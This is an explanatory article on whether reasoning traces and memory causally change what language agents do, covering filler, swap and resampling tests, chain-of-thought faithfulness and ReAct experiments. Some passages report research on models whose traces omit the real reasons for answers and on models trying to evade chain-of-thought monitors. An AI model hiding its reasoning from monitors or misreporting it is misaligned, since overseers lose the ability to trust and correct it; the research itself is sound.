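# Do reasoning traces and memory change what language agents do? Chain-of-thought, ReAct, Reflexion and Generative Agents

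## What it means for a reasoning trace or a memory to cause an action

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to act step by step in an environment, such as a website, a game or a file system, and to read the results. Between reading and acting, most agents write text, such as reasoning about the next action, criticism of failed attempts, or notes and plans for later. Agents that write these texts usually complete more tasks than agents that do not, but the meaning of the texts may not be the reason, and researchers disagree about how much it contributes.

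Later work builds on four systems from 2022 and 2023. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before it answers a question. ReAct places written thoughts between an agent's actions. Reflexion makes an agent write a criticism of a failed attempt before it tries again. Generative Agents is a simulated town whose inhabitants store memories, draw conclusions from them and plan their days. All four used prompts to get general-purpose models to produce this text. Developers have since trained language models, called reasoning models, to write a reasoning trace, which is the text that comes before an answer or action. Some reasoning models can also skip the trace. Qwen3-8B, a small open model used repeatedly in this research, is one of them, so experimenters can compare its behavior with and without a trace while keeping the model the same.

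### The agent loop

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) describes a language agent's cycle as "observe, reason, act, repeat". *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains that this cycle needs a program around the model because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. At every step the program fills a template with stored text, sends this prompt to the model, extracts an action from the reply and carries it out. Anything the agent remembers or plans reaches the model as text in the prompt.

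Much of the research uses *ALFWorld* (2020), a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to cabinet 1". *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reproduces one of the worked examples in a ReAct agent's prompt, where the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. A thought lists the likely places (cabinets, the countertop, the sink) and a plan to check them one by one. The next command is to go to cabinet 1, and the game replies that it contains a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. On a new task, the agent writes thoughts and commands in the same form, and the program adds each of them, with the game's reply, to the next prompt. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

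Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, express this formally. At step t the agent has a context cₜ, which holds all observations and actions so far, and it picks an action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). A thought changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. Its only result is a longer context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

A thought can therefore affect the task only by changing the text from which the model picks its later actions.

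A memory module also influences actions through the prompt, by storing text from earlier steps or tasks and putting some of it back into the prompt later. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the choice of action as aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ), where xₜ is the current input, Mₜ the store, gₜ the agent's goals and R the procedure that reads from the store. An entry that R does not select has no influence on that action. After the action, a second procedure updates the store with what happened. According to *Memory in the Loop*, most designs query the store only once per turn.

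A reflection is text in which an agent draws a conclusion from its own past. Sumers and colleagues give an example from Reflexion, "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which the program adds to the prompt in later attempts. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the program in Generative Agents similarly stores plans, beliefs and observations as sentences and determines how they reach the model when it considers what to do. Designers also decide how long the agent keeps a text. The ReAct-style agent in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) keeps a buffer of past observations and actions (51 in one configuration), but only the most recent thought.

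Two more test environments come up repeatedly. *WebShop* (2022) imitates an online shop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written instruction, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under 140 dollars. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Agents are usually given only the question and have to search for the passages.

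### What a gain could come from

The simplest experiment is an ablation, which removes one component and measures the change in performance. Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts from the worked examples in their prompts and left the actions and observations unchanged. On WebShop, the agent succeeded on 40.0% of instructions with thoughts and 30.1% without them. If the two conditions are otherwise alike, this result shows that having the component matters, but it leaves open which of the component's properties matter, because deleting it removes several at once.

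One candidate is content. A thought might record that the agent has already found the bottle, and the next action might use that fact.

A reasoning trace can also affect an action by giving the model extra computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of processing for each token (a word or part of a word), so a longer text before the action means more processing, whatever the words are. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) cites some theoretical support for this, in results showing that intermediate tokens let a model perform more computational steps in sequence before it answers.

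Verma and colleagues attribute ReAct's performance to the similarity between the task and the examples in its prompts. On ALFWorld, each prompt includes two solved examples of the same type of task, such as putting one object somewhere. In their view, the model retrieves an approximate solution from these examples, which others interpret as reasoning. The ablation is also hard to interpret because the examples' thoughts, which people wrote, contain advice about where things are likely to be and what to do next. Deleting them removes that advice as well as the agent's own thinking.

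An agent that reflects on a failure also gets another attempt, and extra attempts alone can raise its success rate considerably. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability 0.4 on each independent attempt and may stop once it succeeds. With three attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, even if it learns nothing between them. Voting across attempts can also raise accuracy without improving any single attempt. When Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of thought per HotpotQA question and took the most common answer, exact-match accuracy rose from 29.4% to 33.4%.

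Finally, an agent that writes a criticism of its failed attempt has first been told that it failed, and this feedback may be the useful part. In ReAct, Yao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the writing from that of the feedback by running a version whose thoughts could only restate the situation and what remained to be done.

These five explanations could each account for part of the same gain in a system such as Reflexion, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

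### The tests

Several kinds of experiment go beyond deleting a trace or memory. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assembled an early set of these experiments for question answering, and later work has adapted them to agents.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What the result can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes the text | A drop excludes the possibility that the component makes no difference; all five explanations survive |
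| Filler | Replaces the text with meaningless text, usually of equal length | If the gain disappears, extra tokens alone do not explain it; if it survives, content is unnecessary for it |
| Corruption | Inserts an error into the text | If the action follows the error, the text is more than decoration |
| Swap | Supplies a trace written for a different situation | If the action follows the foreign trace, length and style cannot explain the change |
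| Resampling | Lets the model write the step again and continue from there | A changed action cannot be a reaction to text the model would never have produced |

None of these controls for examples, attempts or feedback by itself. That requires matched comparisons: the same examples in both conditions, the same number of attempts without any reflection, and the same notice of failure without the written criticism. A row of filler dots gives the model more positions to compute over, but it cannot carry an intermediate result from one written step to the next. So if filler does not help, that does not rule out every form of the computation hypothesis.

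Filler is still a useful control, as an experiment in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) illustrates. Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. With reasoning switched off, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, that fell to 23.2%, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. Cutting the trace short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the model's apparent dependence on its reasoning came from disturbing the format, which pushed it back towards speaking at every opportunity. Compared with filler, the first half of the real trace moved decisions back towards the original ones. Mendi and Bent describe this content effect (the part of a component's effect that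 depends on the meaning of its text) as modest but statistically reliable.

The mistake also affects training. Mendi and Bent also gave the model a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they truncated its trace. They hoped this would make it rely more on its reasoning, but it did not. Their explanation is that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a trace, regardless of its content.

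Resampling addresses a different concern, that a model may behave oddly because the experimenter has given it odd text. For this reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) has the unchanged agent take a step again instead of removing the step. In *Thought Branches*, Macar (2025) reports that edits from outside have small and unstable effects in decision tasks compared with resampling. However, after a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea again two sentences later. Macar therefore resamples until the idea stays away, counts how many rounds this takes, and only then measures the effect. Resampling cannot show how the agent would treat a thought it would never write, so an experimenter still needs a swap or a corruption to test that.

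### Two effects, and an invented example

Let S stand for the share of tasks that an agent solves under a given condition. Then

total effect = S(own trace) − S(no trace)

content effect = S(own trace) − S(filler)

Mouseli and Moayedi use the same kind of difference, but compare rates of rule-breaking instead of success. They caution that comparing runs with and without a trace does not hold the amount of computation fixed. The filler condition is meant to reduce this difference in computation.

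In an invented example, an agent succeeds 40% of the time without a trace, 60% with its own trace, 55% with filler and 20% with a trace from another task. The total effect is 20 percentage points, and the content effect is 5. The agent still gains the other 15 points when dots replace every word of its trace, so three quarters of the gain does not need the content.

The last figure shows that the model uses the content of its trace. If it ignored the words, it should do about as well with a foreign trace as with filler, around 55%. It manages only 20%, which is worse than with no trace at all. This is consistent with the small content effect if the agent's own trace mostly spells out what the model would have done anyway. Replacing the words with filler then makes little difference, while a trace about the wrong cabinet sends the agent to the wrong cabinet. The content effect measures how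 much the words help the agent, which can be small even when the swap shows that they can strongly influence its actions.

Swapping in different reasoning does steer a model's choice of action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests this on 396 pairs of decisions by pasting part of the reasoning from one into the prompt of the other. On average, the model then gave the action that belonged to the pasted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original action 0.13 to 0.17. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a corruption test on 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions, in which a model without the paper's training followed a plausible but wrong rationale 81.75% of the time.

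A small difference in success rate can hide many changes in individual tasks. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with its own trace and 55 with filler, it may have lost five tasks, or lost 25 and gained 20 others. Many experiments therefore also count how often the action changes. Filler can also lower accuracy by itself, which makes the effect of the trace's content look larger than it is. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy fell on some tasks when the row of dots used as filler grew long, perhaps because the model's training data contained nothing similar.

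In an agent, the measured effect of a step also depends on when it is measured. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision and still matter a great deal, because it changed what a later step did. For example, a thought that sends the agent to the fridge may be irrelevant once the agent holds the apple, but the agent would not have the apple without it. An experiment that measures only the next action and one that measures only final success can therefore give opposite results for the same thought, and both results can be correct.

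### When the action stays the same

Suppose an ALFWorld agent is standing at the toilet with the spray bottle in hand and writes that it should now put the bottle down. If we delete the thought and the agent still puts the bottle down, the task description was enough to produce the action. The agent may still have used the thought in the original run, because either the thought or the task description could lead to the action, and the experiment removed only the thought.

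Such cases are common on easy tasks. The model that Lanham and colleagues studied got 96% of one set of school science questions right with or without a chain of thought, and on that set and two similar ones the chain changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, where the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* finds that within single decisions, too, the reasoning text has less influence once the model already strongly prefers an action. A study that mostly tests decisions where the model already has a strong preference will therefore find that most traces have little effect.

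Some scoring rules ignore this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the filler test that replaces the entire chain with three dots, then scores the chain 1 (faithful) if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. A chain that the model used but did not need therefore scores 0, the same as one it ignored. Swapping or corrupting the text is more informative here, provided that the new text points away from what the model would do by default. If the action follows the new text, then the text can steer this decision, but the result does not show how much the original text steered it.

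### Causal use and faithfulness

The same score also doesn't distinguish causal use from faithfulness, though a trace can have one without the other. A trace is causally used if changing it changes what the agent does. It is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", the definition that Lanham and colleagues adopt.

A shopping agent might favor whichever product the shop lists first. Its trace gives the reason as best value, and the agent buys the product. If the trace is rewritten to recommend the third product, the agent buys the third. The trace controls the purchase, even though it omits the real reason for the original choice, the product's position on the page. Conversely, Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning a model produces after its conclusion is fixed may still correctly describe how it reached that conclusion, though they expect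 more ways for such reasoning to go wrong.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) measures separately whether a trace influences an answer and whether the model reports that influence. The experimenters inserted a hint into the traces of three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen3. Across 50 questions and 100 samples per condition, they counted how often the answers still contained an element that the models would normally include. A large drop would mean that the hint had influenced the answer. The experimenters could check whether the model reported this influence because they had inserted the hint themselves. An ordinary trace can't be checked this way because, as Lanham and colleagues concede of their own tests, nobody has independent access to a model's real reasoning.

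## Chain-of-thought: written steps in question answering

Question answering is the simplest setting in which to test a reasoning trace. The model has no environment to explore and its only action is to answer, so a trace can matter only by changing the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a word problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved example about buying tennis balls that gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the researchers added the working to that example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. In the experiments, most prompts contained eight such worked examples, and the models received no further training.

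Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps, and that of the largest GPT-3 model from 15.6% to 46.9%. On problems that need one operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the written steps, and GPT-3 did slightly worse with them. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also did worse with the steps, because the ones they wrote were fluent but illogical.

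Wei and colleagues also ran three controls on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a set of mostly easier problems.

| What the model writes, following the examples | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
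| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 |

In the last row, the prompts contain the same worked solutions, but the model gives its answer before it writes any steps of its own. The gain disappears, so reading good examples was not enough to produce it.

The examples in the prompt still matter a lot for some tasks. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. In preliminary experiments on reversing a list of five items, two researchers could not write a working prompt, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

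The dots are weaker evidence against extra computation as the explanation. There were few of them, one for each character in the equation, and the models had not been trained to use them. To judge this control, we need to know what kind of computation dots could add.

### Why writing adds computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layer below has computed for the same and earlier positions, so a calculation in one pass can have no more successive steps than the model has layers. A longer prompt lets the model work on more positions in parallel, but it does not add layers. When the model writes a token, that token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one.

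Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turn this into a series of theorems. If f is the function that picks the next token and x is the input, then k written tokens give

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

where the dot means that the new token joins the end of the text. What a transformer can compute depends on how k grows with n, the length of the input.

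| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most those solvable with an amount of memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Includes simulating any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates its state |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

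For example, a transformer that answers immediately cannot determine whether a route connects two points for networks of every size, but it can if it first writes roughly n² tokens. The negative results assume standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory, and the positive ones use an idealized transformer. The positive results also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that a model uses its trace in this way.

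The proofs help explain why the content of the written steps could matter. In these proofs, the transformer typically imitates a simpler machine one step at a time and uses the generated tokens to record the machine's state and memory, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Replacing those tokens with dots would erase that record.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a puzzle equivalent to turning an object that has 60 possible orientations. The model is given a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation. Small transformers that learned to write down the running result after every rotation solved the puzzle perfectly for up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected by chance.

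Without a trace, a model with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Models trained to write only every second running result, or fewer, did no better than chance.

He and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let c be the *ceiling* of a task, the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. After filler replaces the trace, a transformer's accuracy cannot exceed c, however its developers trained it. In the notation used earlier for the content effect,

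S(own trace) − S(filler) ≥ S(own trace) − c

If a model scores 90% on a task where it could score at most 30% without using the content of its trace, at least 60 points must come from that content. This means only that the answers depend on which tokens the model wrote. The theorem would also hold if the trace were in a private code that no person could read. Nobody knows the maximum score without trace content on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, so the bound can't be calculated for them.

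### What a row of dots can do

Filler, such as a row of dots, can still help with work that a model can do in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with the 3SUM problem. The model is given a list of short digit strings and has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10 in every digit position. Each dot can be used to test one pair of strings, independently of the other pairs. One layer adds the pair, and the next checks for a third string that brings the sum to zero.

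On lists of 12, a small transformer trained from scratch reached 66% accuracy without intermediate tokens, close to guessing on this dataset, and 100% with dots. The version without dots was trained for five times as many steps. To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and gave it access to only some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available.

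Training on dots alone did not teach the model to use them. Accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than with immediate answers. The model also needed training on written solutions that broke the problem into the same independent pairs. When later steps in the solutions depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people explain their reasoning, the training transferred to the dots in only one of nine runs, and the model in that run made little use of the dots.

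Pfau and colleagues showed that meaningless tokens can add useful computation, but not that language models were using them this way in practice. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

Later work found that filler helps some larger models. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler between a question and its answer for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained to use it. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. A Qwen model of comparable scale gained nothing on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense if the model needs to have read the question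 to compute anything useful over the dots.

Brauer and colleagues then copied the model's stored internal states at the dots from one question to a second, which added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the copied states moved the first question's answer from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The states at the dots carried information about a particular calculation that a reader could not see in the text.

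This is compatible with the theorems, because filler adds room for parallel work but no extra layers. In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. But a large model may do a good deal of hidden computation in a run with dots, so a small difference between the trace and filler results no longer means that the model did little reasoning.

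### The first causal tests

While this work examined what traces could achieve, two studies from 2023 intervened on language models to find out what effect their traces actually had.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts and checked whether the models' traces mentioned them. In one version, they reordered the options in the solved multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). Models tended to choose (A) on a new question too, and gave plausible reasons for the choice without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks.

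The traces were therefore unfaithful, but the models may still have used them. A bias towards (A) could lead a model to write a bad argument for (A), and that argument could then produce the answer. An experiment that changes only the prompt cannot distinguish this from the bias affecting the answer directly, without the trace.

Lanham and colleagues, whose filler test appears above, also ran three tests that edited the trace. In the first, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer immediately, to see how early it could give its final answer. In the second, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. In the third, another model reworded the beginning of the trace, to check whether the exact phrasing carried information beyond its meaning. Rewording made little difference to accuracy. In the other two tests, models relied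 heavily on the trace for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written steps. One likely reason is that a larger model can answer more questions without a trace. On the easy science questions described earlier, for instance, a trace could add little. So a finding about one model's traces on one benchmark does not automatically apply to a stronger model or a harder benchmark.

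### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer traces than the prompted models in these early experiments. Their training might have made the traces either more necessary for reaching an answer or more accurate about how the model reached it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested the second possibility by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is (A). If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the researchers counted the hint as used and checked whether the trace acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Brauer and colleagues summarize the rates as often below 20%, but substantially higher in some settings. Training models to reason at length had not solved the problem that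 Turpin and colleagues found.

A trace may also contain steps that the model doesn't use. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose the True-Thinking Score, which estimates how much each sentence of a trace affects the answer. They add a random number between −3 and 3 to the figures in a sentence, or delete the sentence if it has no figures. Then they append the words "The final result is" and measure the probability the model gives to the answer it reaches with its full trace.

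They do this twice for each step s, once with the preceding steps C intact and once with an altered version C′ in which the figures are wrong. If s′ is the altered step and q the question, then

N = P(y\* | q, C, s) − P(y\* | q, C, s′)

F = P(y\* | q, C′, s) − P(y\* | q, C′, s′)

TTS(s) = ½ (|N| + |F|)

N measures whether a step is necessary for the answer when the earlier steps are intact, and F measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. We need both measures because a trace often reaches the same result twice.

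Suppose a model calculates an area and then checks it by another method. If the earlier work is intact, altering the check might lower the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94, so N is 0.01. If the earlier work contains errors, the answer's probability might be 0.60 with a correct check and 0.10 with an altered one, so F is 0.50. The score is 0.255. Measuring only N would wrongly make the check look useless.

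Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal effect, which in their main comparison means a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, met this definition. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations. Steps with high and low scores alternated within the same trace, so the steps with more effect were not confined to one part of it.

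A few steps had very large effects. In a smaller Qwen model's traces on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, steps scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

Self-checking steps, where a model writes something like "wait, let me verify", could also be decorative. In a post on an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that 12% of these steps in the Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues could sometimes make a check affect a model's answer when it otherwise would not. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the states while the model processed the check. At best, this corrected about 51% of the answers that were wrong because a correct check had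 not affected them.

The score probably overstates how much of a trace is dispensable, because the model has to answer immediately after each step. The score therefore misses a step that matters only through what the model writes next, like the earlier thought that sends an agent to the fridge. Early in a hard problem, the probability of the right answer may also be close to zero whether or not a step is correct, so both differences will be tiny even if the step is essential. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, which could reflect this problem or could mean that later steps matter more. They describe the score as an approximate probe that may miss some causal pathways.

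Zhao and colleagues' pruning experiments address part of the problem. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from finished traces preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The remaining steps may still contain results that the model needed the deleted steps to produce, so this alone is not decisive. Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned traces gave better evidence. The model then wrote shorter traces, averaging 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper reports it as 66%, which is roughly the proportion that remains.

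### The argument from task difficulty

Some researchers reply that these findings come mostly from tasks a model could do without its trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a sufficiently hard task takes more successive steps than a transformer can perform in one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results, where a person or another program might notice a plan to misbehave. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models given such tasks struggled to hide what they were doing without significant help. They suggest judging a trace by whether it lets a monitor catch bad behavior, which is a lower standard than requiring a full account of the model's reasoning.

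Zhao and colleagues see their results as evidence against the idea that harder problems make reasoning more faithful, because models wrote many decorative steps even on AIME. Experiments by He and colleagues on the same contest suggest the opposite. They let four open reasoning models finish their traces, then replaced each trace with filler and made the model answer at once. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points, and with an empty trace it solved none of the problems. On a 500-problem version of MATH, the four models' accuracy fell by between 52 and 60 points. Several kinds of replacement gave similar results, so extra tokens alone explain little of the gain from reasoning traces in these experiments.

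He and colleagues also cut the traces short. With the first half of its trace, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly, and in 38% of cases that half already contained the answer. With three quarters, the figures were 60% and 68%. If the model had known the answers from the start and merely written justifications for them, it should have been able to give them earlier. (Some agent decisions do turn out to be settled early, as later experiments with games show.)

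The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns the whole trace and the other concerns individual steps. If a trace had ten essential steps and twenty redundant ones, the model would fail without the trace, even though most of the steps contributed nothing. The difficulty argument holds up for the trace as a whole on these benchmarks, but it gives much less assurance about any particular sentence that a monitor reads.

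A finished trace usually states the answer, which complicates the deletion test because the model may simply copy it. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, which suggests that at the end the model only needs to find the right sentence. Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as an empty trace, although the answer was still present in 33% to 45% of the shuffled traces. These experiments show that the model worked out the answer while writing the trace, but they don't show which steps led to it. To find that out, researchers have to change a step and let the model continue, as the injection and resampling experiments on agents do.

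Difficulty also depends on what else is in the prompt. An AIME problem may require a long calculation, but not if a hint gives the answer, because the model can copy it and write a plausible derivation around it. The results of Chen and colleagues therefore do not refute the difficulty argument, but the argument gives little assurance when a model has found a shortcut. Even the steps a model needs for its calculation need not include its reason for choosing one goal or source over another. Developers of frontier models in 2026 generally describe reasoning traces as useful but incomplete evidence of how their models reach an answer.

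As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out the steps. In the tests by He and colleagues, accuracy on the MATH problems with the trace removed ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model. But the share of accuracy that depended on the trace stayed roughly constant across model sizes, because the larger models also solved more problems with a trace. A fixed benchmark must eventually become easier for stronger models, but people can then give those models harder work.

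A language agent's need for a reasoning trace depends on how hard each decision is. Choosing which cabinet to open next takes far fewer successive reasoning steps than solving an AIME problem, even if the whole chore takes fifty actions. The environment also stores intermediate results, which return to the prompt as a new observation after every action. There is therefore less reason to think a trace is necessary for many single actions than for competition mathematics.

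## ReAct: thoughts written between actions

Chain-of-thought prompting lets a model reason once, before it answers. An agent acts many times, and what it learns from each action can change what it should do next. ReAct therefore lets the model write new thoughts between its actions.

### How ReAct works

Yao and colleagues describe the method as a larger action space. An ordinary agent picks each action from a set A, such as the commands of a game. A ReAct agent picks from

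 A ∪ L

where L contains every possible piece of text. If the model picks a command, the environment carries it out. If it picks a thought, only the context changes. In ALFWorld, a thought looks like a command that begins with "think:", and the reply is always "OK."

Because the language space L is unlimited, an agent with no knowledge of language would find it very hard to learn which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues therefore used a pretrained language model, PaLM 540B, and gave it no further training in their main experiments. Its prompt contained complete trajectories from people who had solved similar tasks and typed their thoughts alongside their actions. The model saw six of these examples for HotpotQA, two for each ALFWorld game and one for WebShop.

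In the HotpotQA examples, a thought comes before every action. An ALFWorld game can take more than 50 actions, so thoughts are sparse there and the model decides when to write one. In the ALFWorld examples, thoughts are used to divide the goal into steps, note when a step is complete, choose the next step, or suggest where an object is likely to be.

### One game, three agents

Yao and colleagues print three attempts at an ALFWorld game in which the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop.

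The ReAct agent first plans to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop. In its next thought, it lists places where a knife might be and proposes to check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. It goes to six cabinets and three drawers, without opening the closed ones, and finds a knife on countertop 2, the eleventh place it visits. It then writes a short thought before each stage. After picking up the knife, for example, it writes that it now has to clean it at the sink. It does so, puts the knife on countertop 1 and solves the game.

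The agent without thoughts finds the same knife in the second place it looks. It then goes to another countertop and tries to use the sink to clean the knife from there, but the game returns "Nothing happens." It walks around the three countertops, repeating the same commands, until the attempt ends.

The third agent, ReAct-IM, writes a restricted kind of thought modeled on Inner Monologue, an earlier system for controlling robots. It can break down the goal and state the current step, but its examples contain no thoughts that judge whether a step is complete, choose the next one or suggest where to look. In this game it writes "I need to find a clean knife", picks up the dirty knife, puts it on the countertop and then keeps trying to put the knife there again. Yao and colleagues suggest that the words "clean knife" led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

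In this game, the list of likely places made the ReAct agent's search longer. The thoughts seem to have helped only after the search, with the order of the steps.

### The controlled comparisons

For each type of ALFWorld task, Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories and made six prompts from ordered pairs of them. They tested every prompt on 134 new games. The act-only prompts used the same trajectories without the thoughts.

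| Agent | Average over six prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | not reported | 45% |
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| ReAct-IM | 48% | 53% |

Even the worst ReAct prompt solved 48% of the games, more than the best act-only prompt. On average, ReAct prompts solved 62% more games than the matching act-only prompts, which implies an act-only average of roughly 35%. ReAct also worked with GPT-3, which solved 78.4% of the games using the best ReAct prompt.

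It is less clear how much of the gain depends on the content of the thoughts. On average, ReAct-IM's restricted thoughts account for about 13 of the 22 points between acting alone and ReAct. With the best prompts, they account for only 8 of 26. The two agents also differ in how often they write, because ReAct-IM repeats a thought before almost every action. Although Yao and colleagues illustrate ReAct-IM's weakness with a cleaning task, it did better than ReAct on those tasks, averaging 59% against 39%.

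The choice of prompt also affects the comparison. The best results for the six task types average 64% for the act-only agent and 75% for ReAct, compared with overall scores of 45% and 71%. The averages are higher presumably because the best prompt differs by task type. If a designer could pick a prompt for each type, the advantage of writing thoughts would shrink from 26 points to about 11. The act-only prompt printed in the paper also still contains one thought, about where to put a clean lettuce. If the experiments used this version, the act-only condition was not quite free of thoughts.

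Thoughts raised the success rate on WebShop by about 10 points. In one printed example, a customer asks for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for less than 50 dollars. The act-only agent opens the first product listed, a pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and buys it. The ReAct agent compares three products in a thought and opens the right one. It then writes that the pack of 6 "seems good to buy", but selects the pack of 16. The purchase gets full marks because this last choice followed the customer's instruction, even though it contradicted the agent's own thought.

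The gain on HotpotQA was much smaller. ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions correctly and the act-only agent 25.7%. Both scored lower than the same model without search, which got 29.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 28.7% when it answered immediately. ReAct's search tool was weak. It returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page if the agent gave the right title, and a list of similar titles otherwise.

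Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method to find out why they failed. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures came from faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated earlier thoughts and actions, and another 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought scored 56.3%. The act-only agent scored 58.9% without writing any thoughts, which is more than half of ReAct's gain over chain-of-thought.

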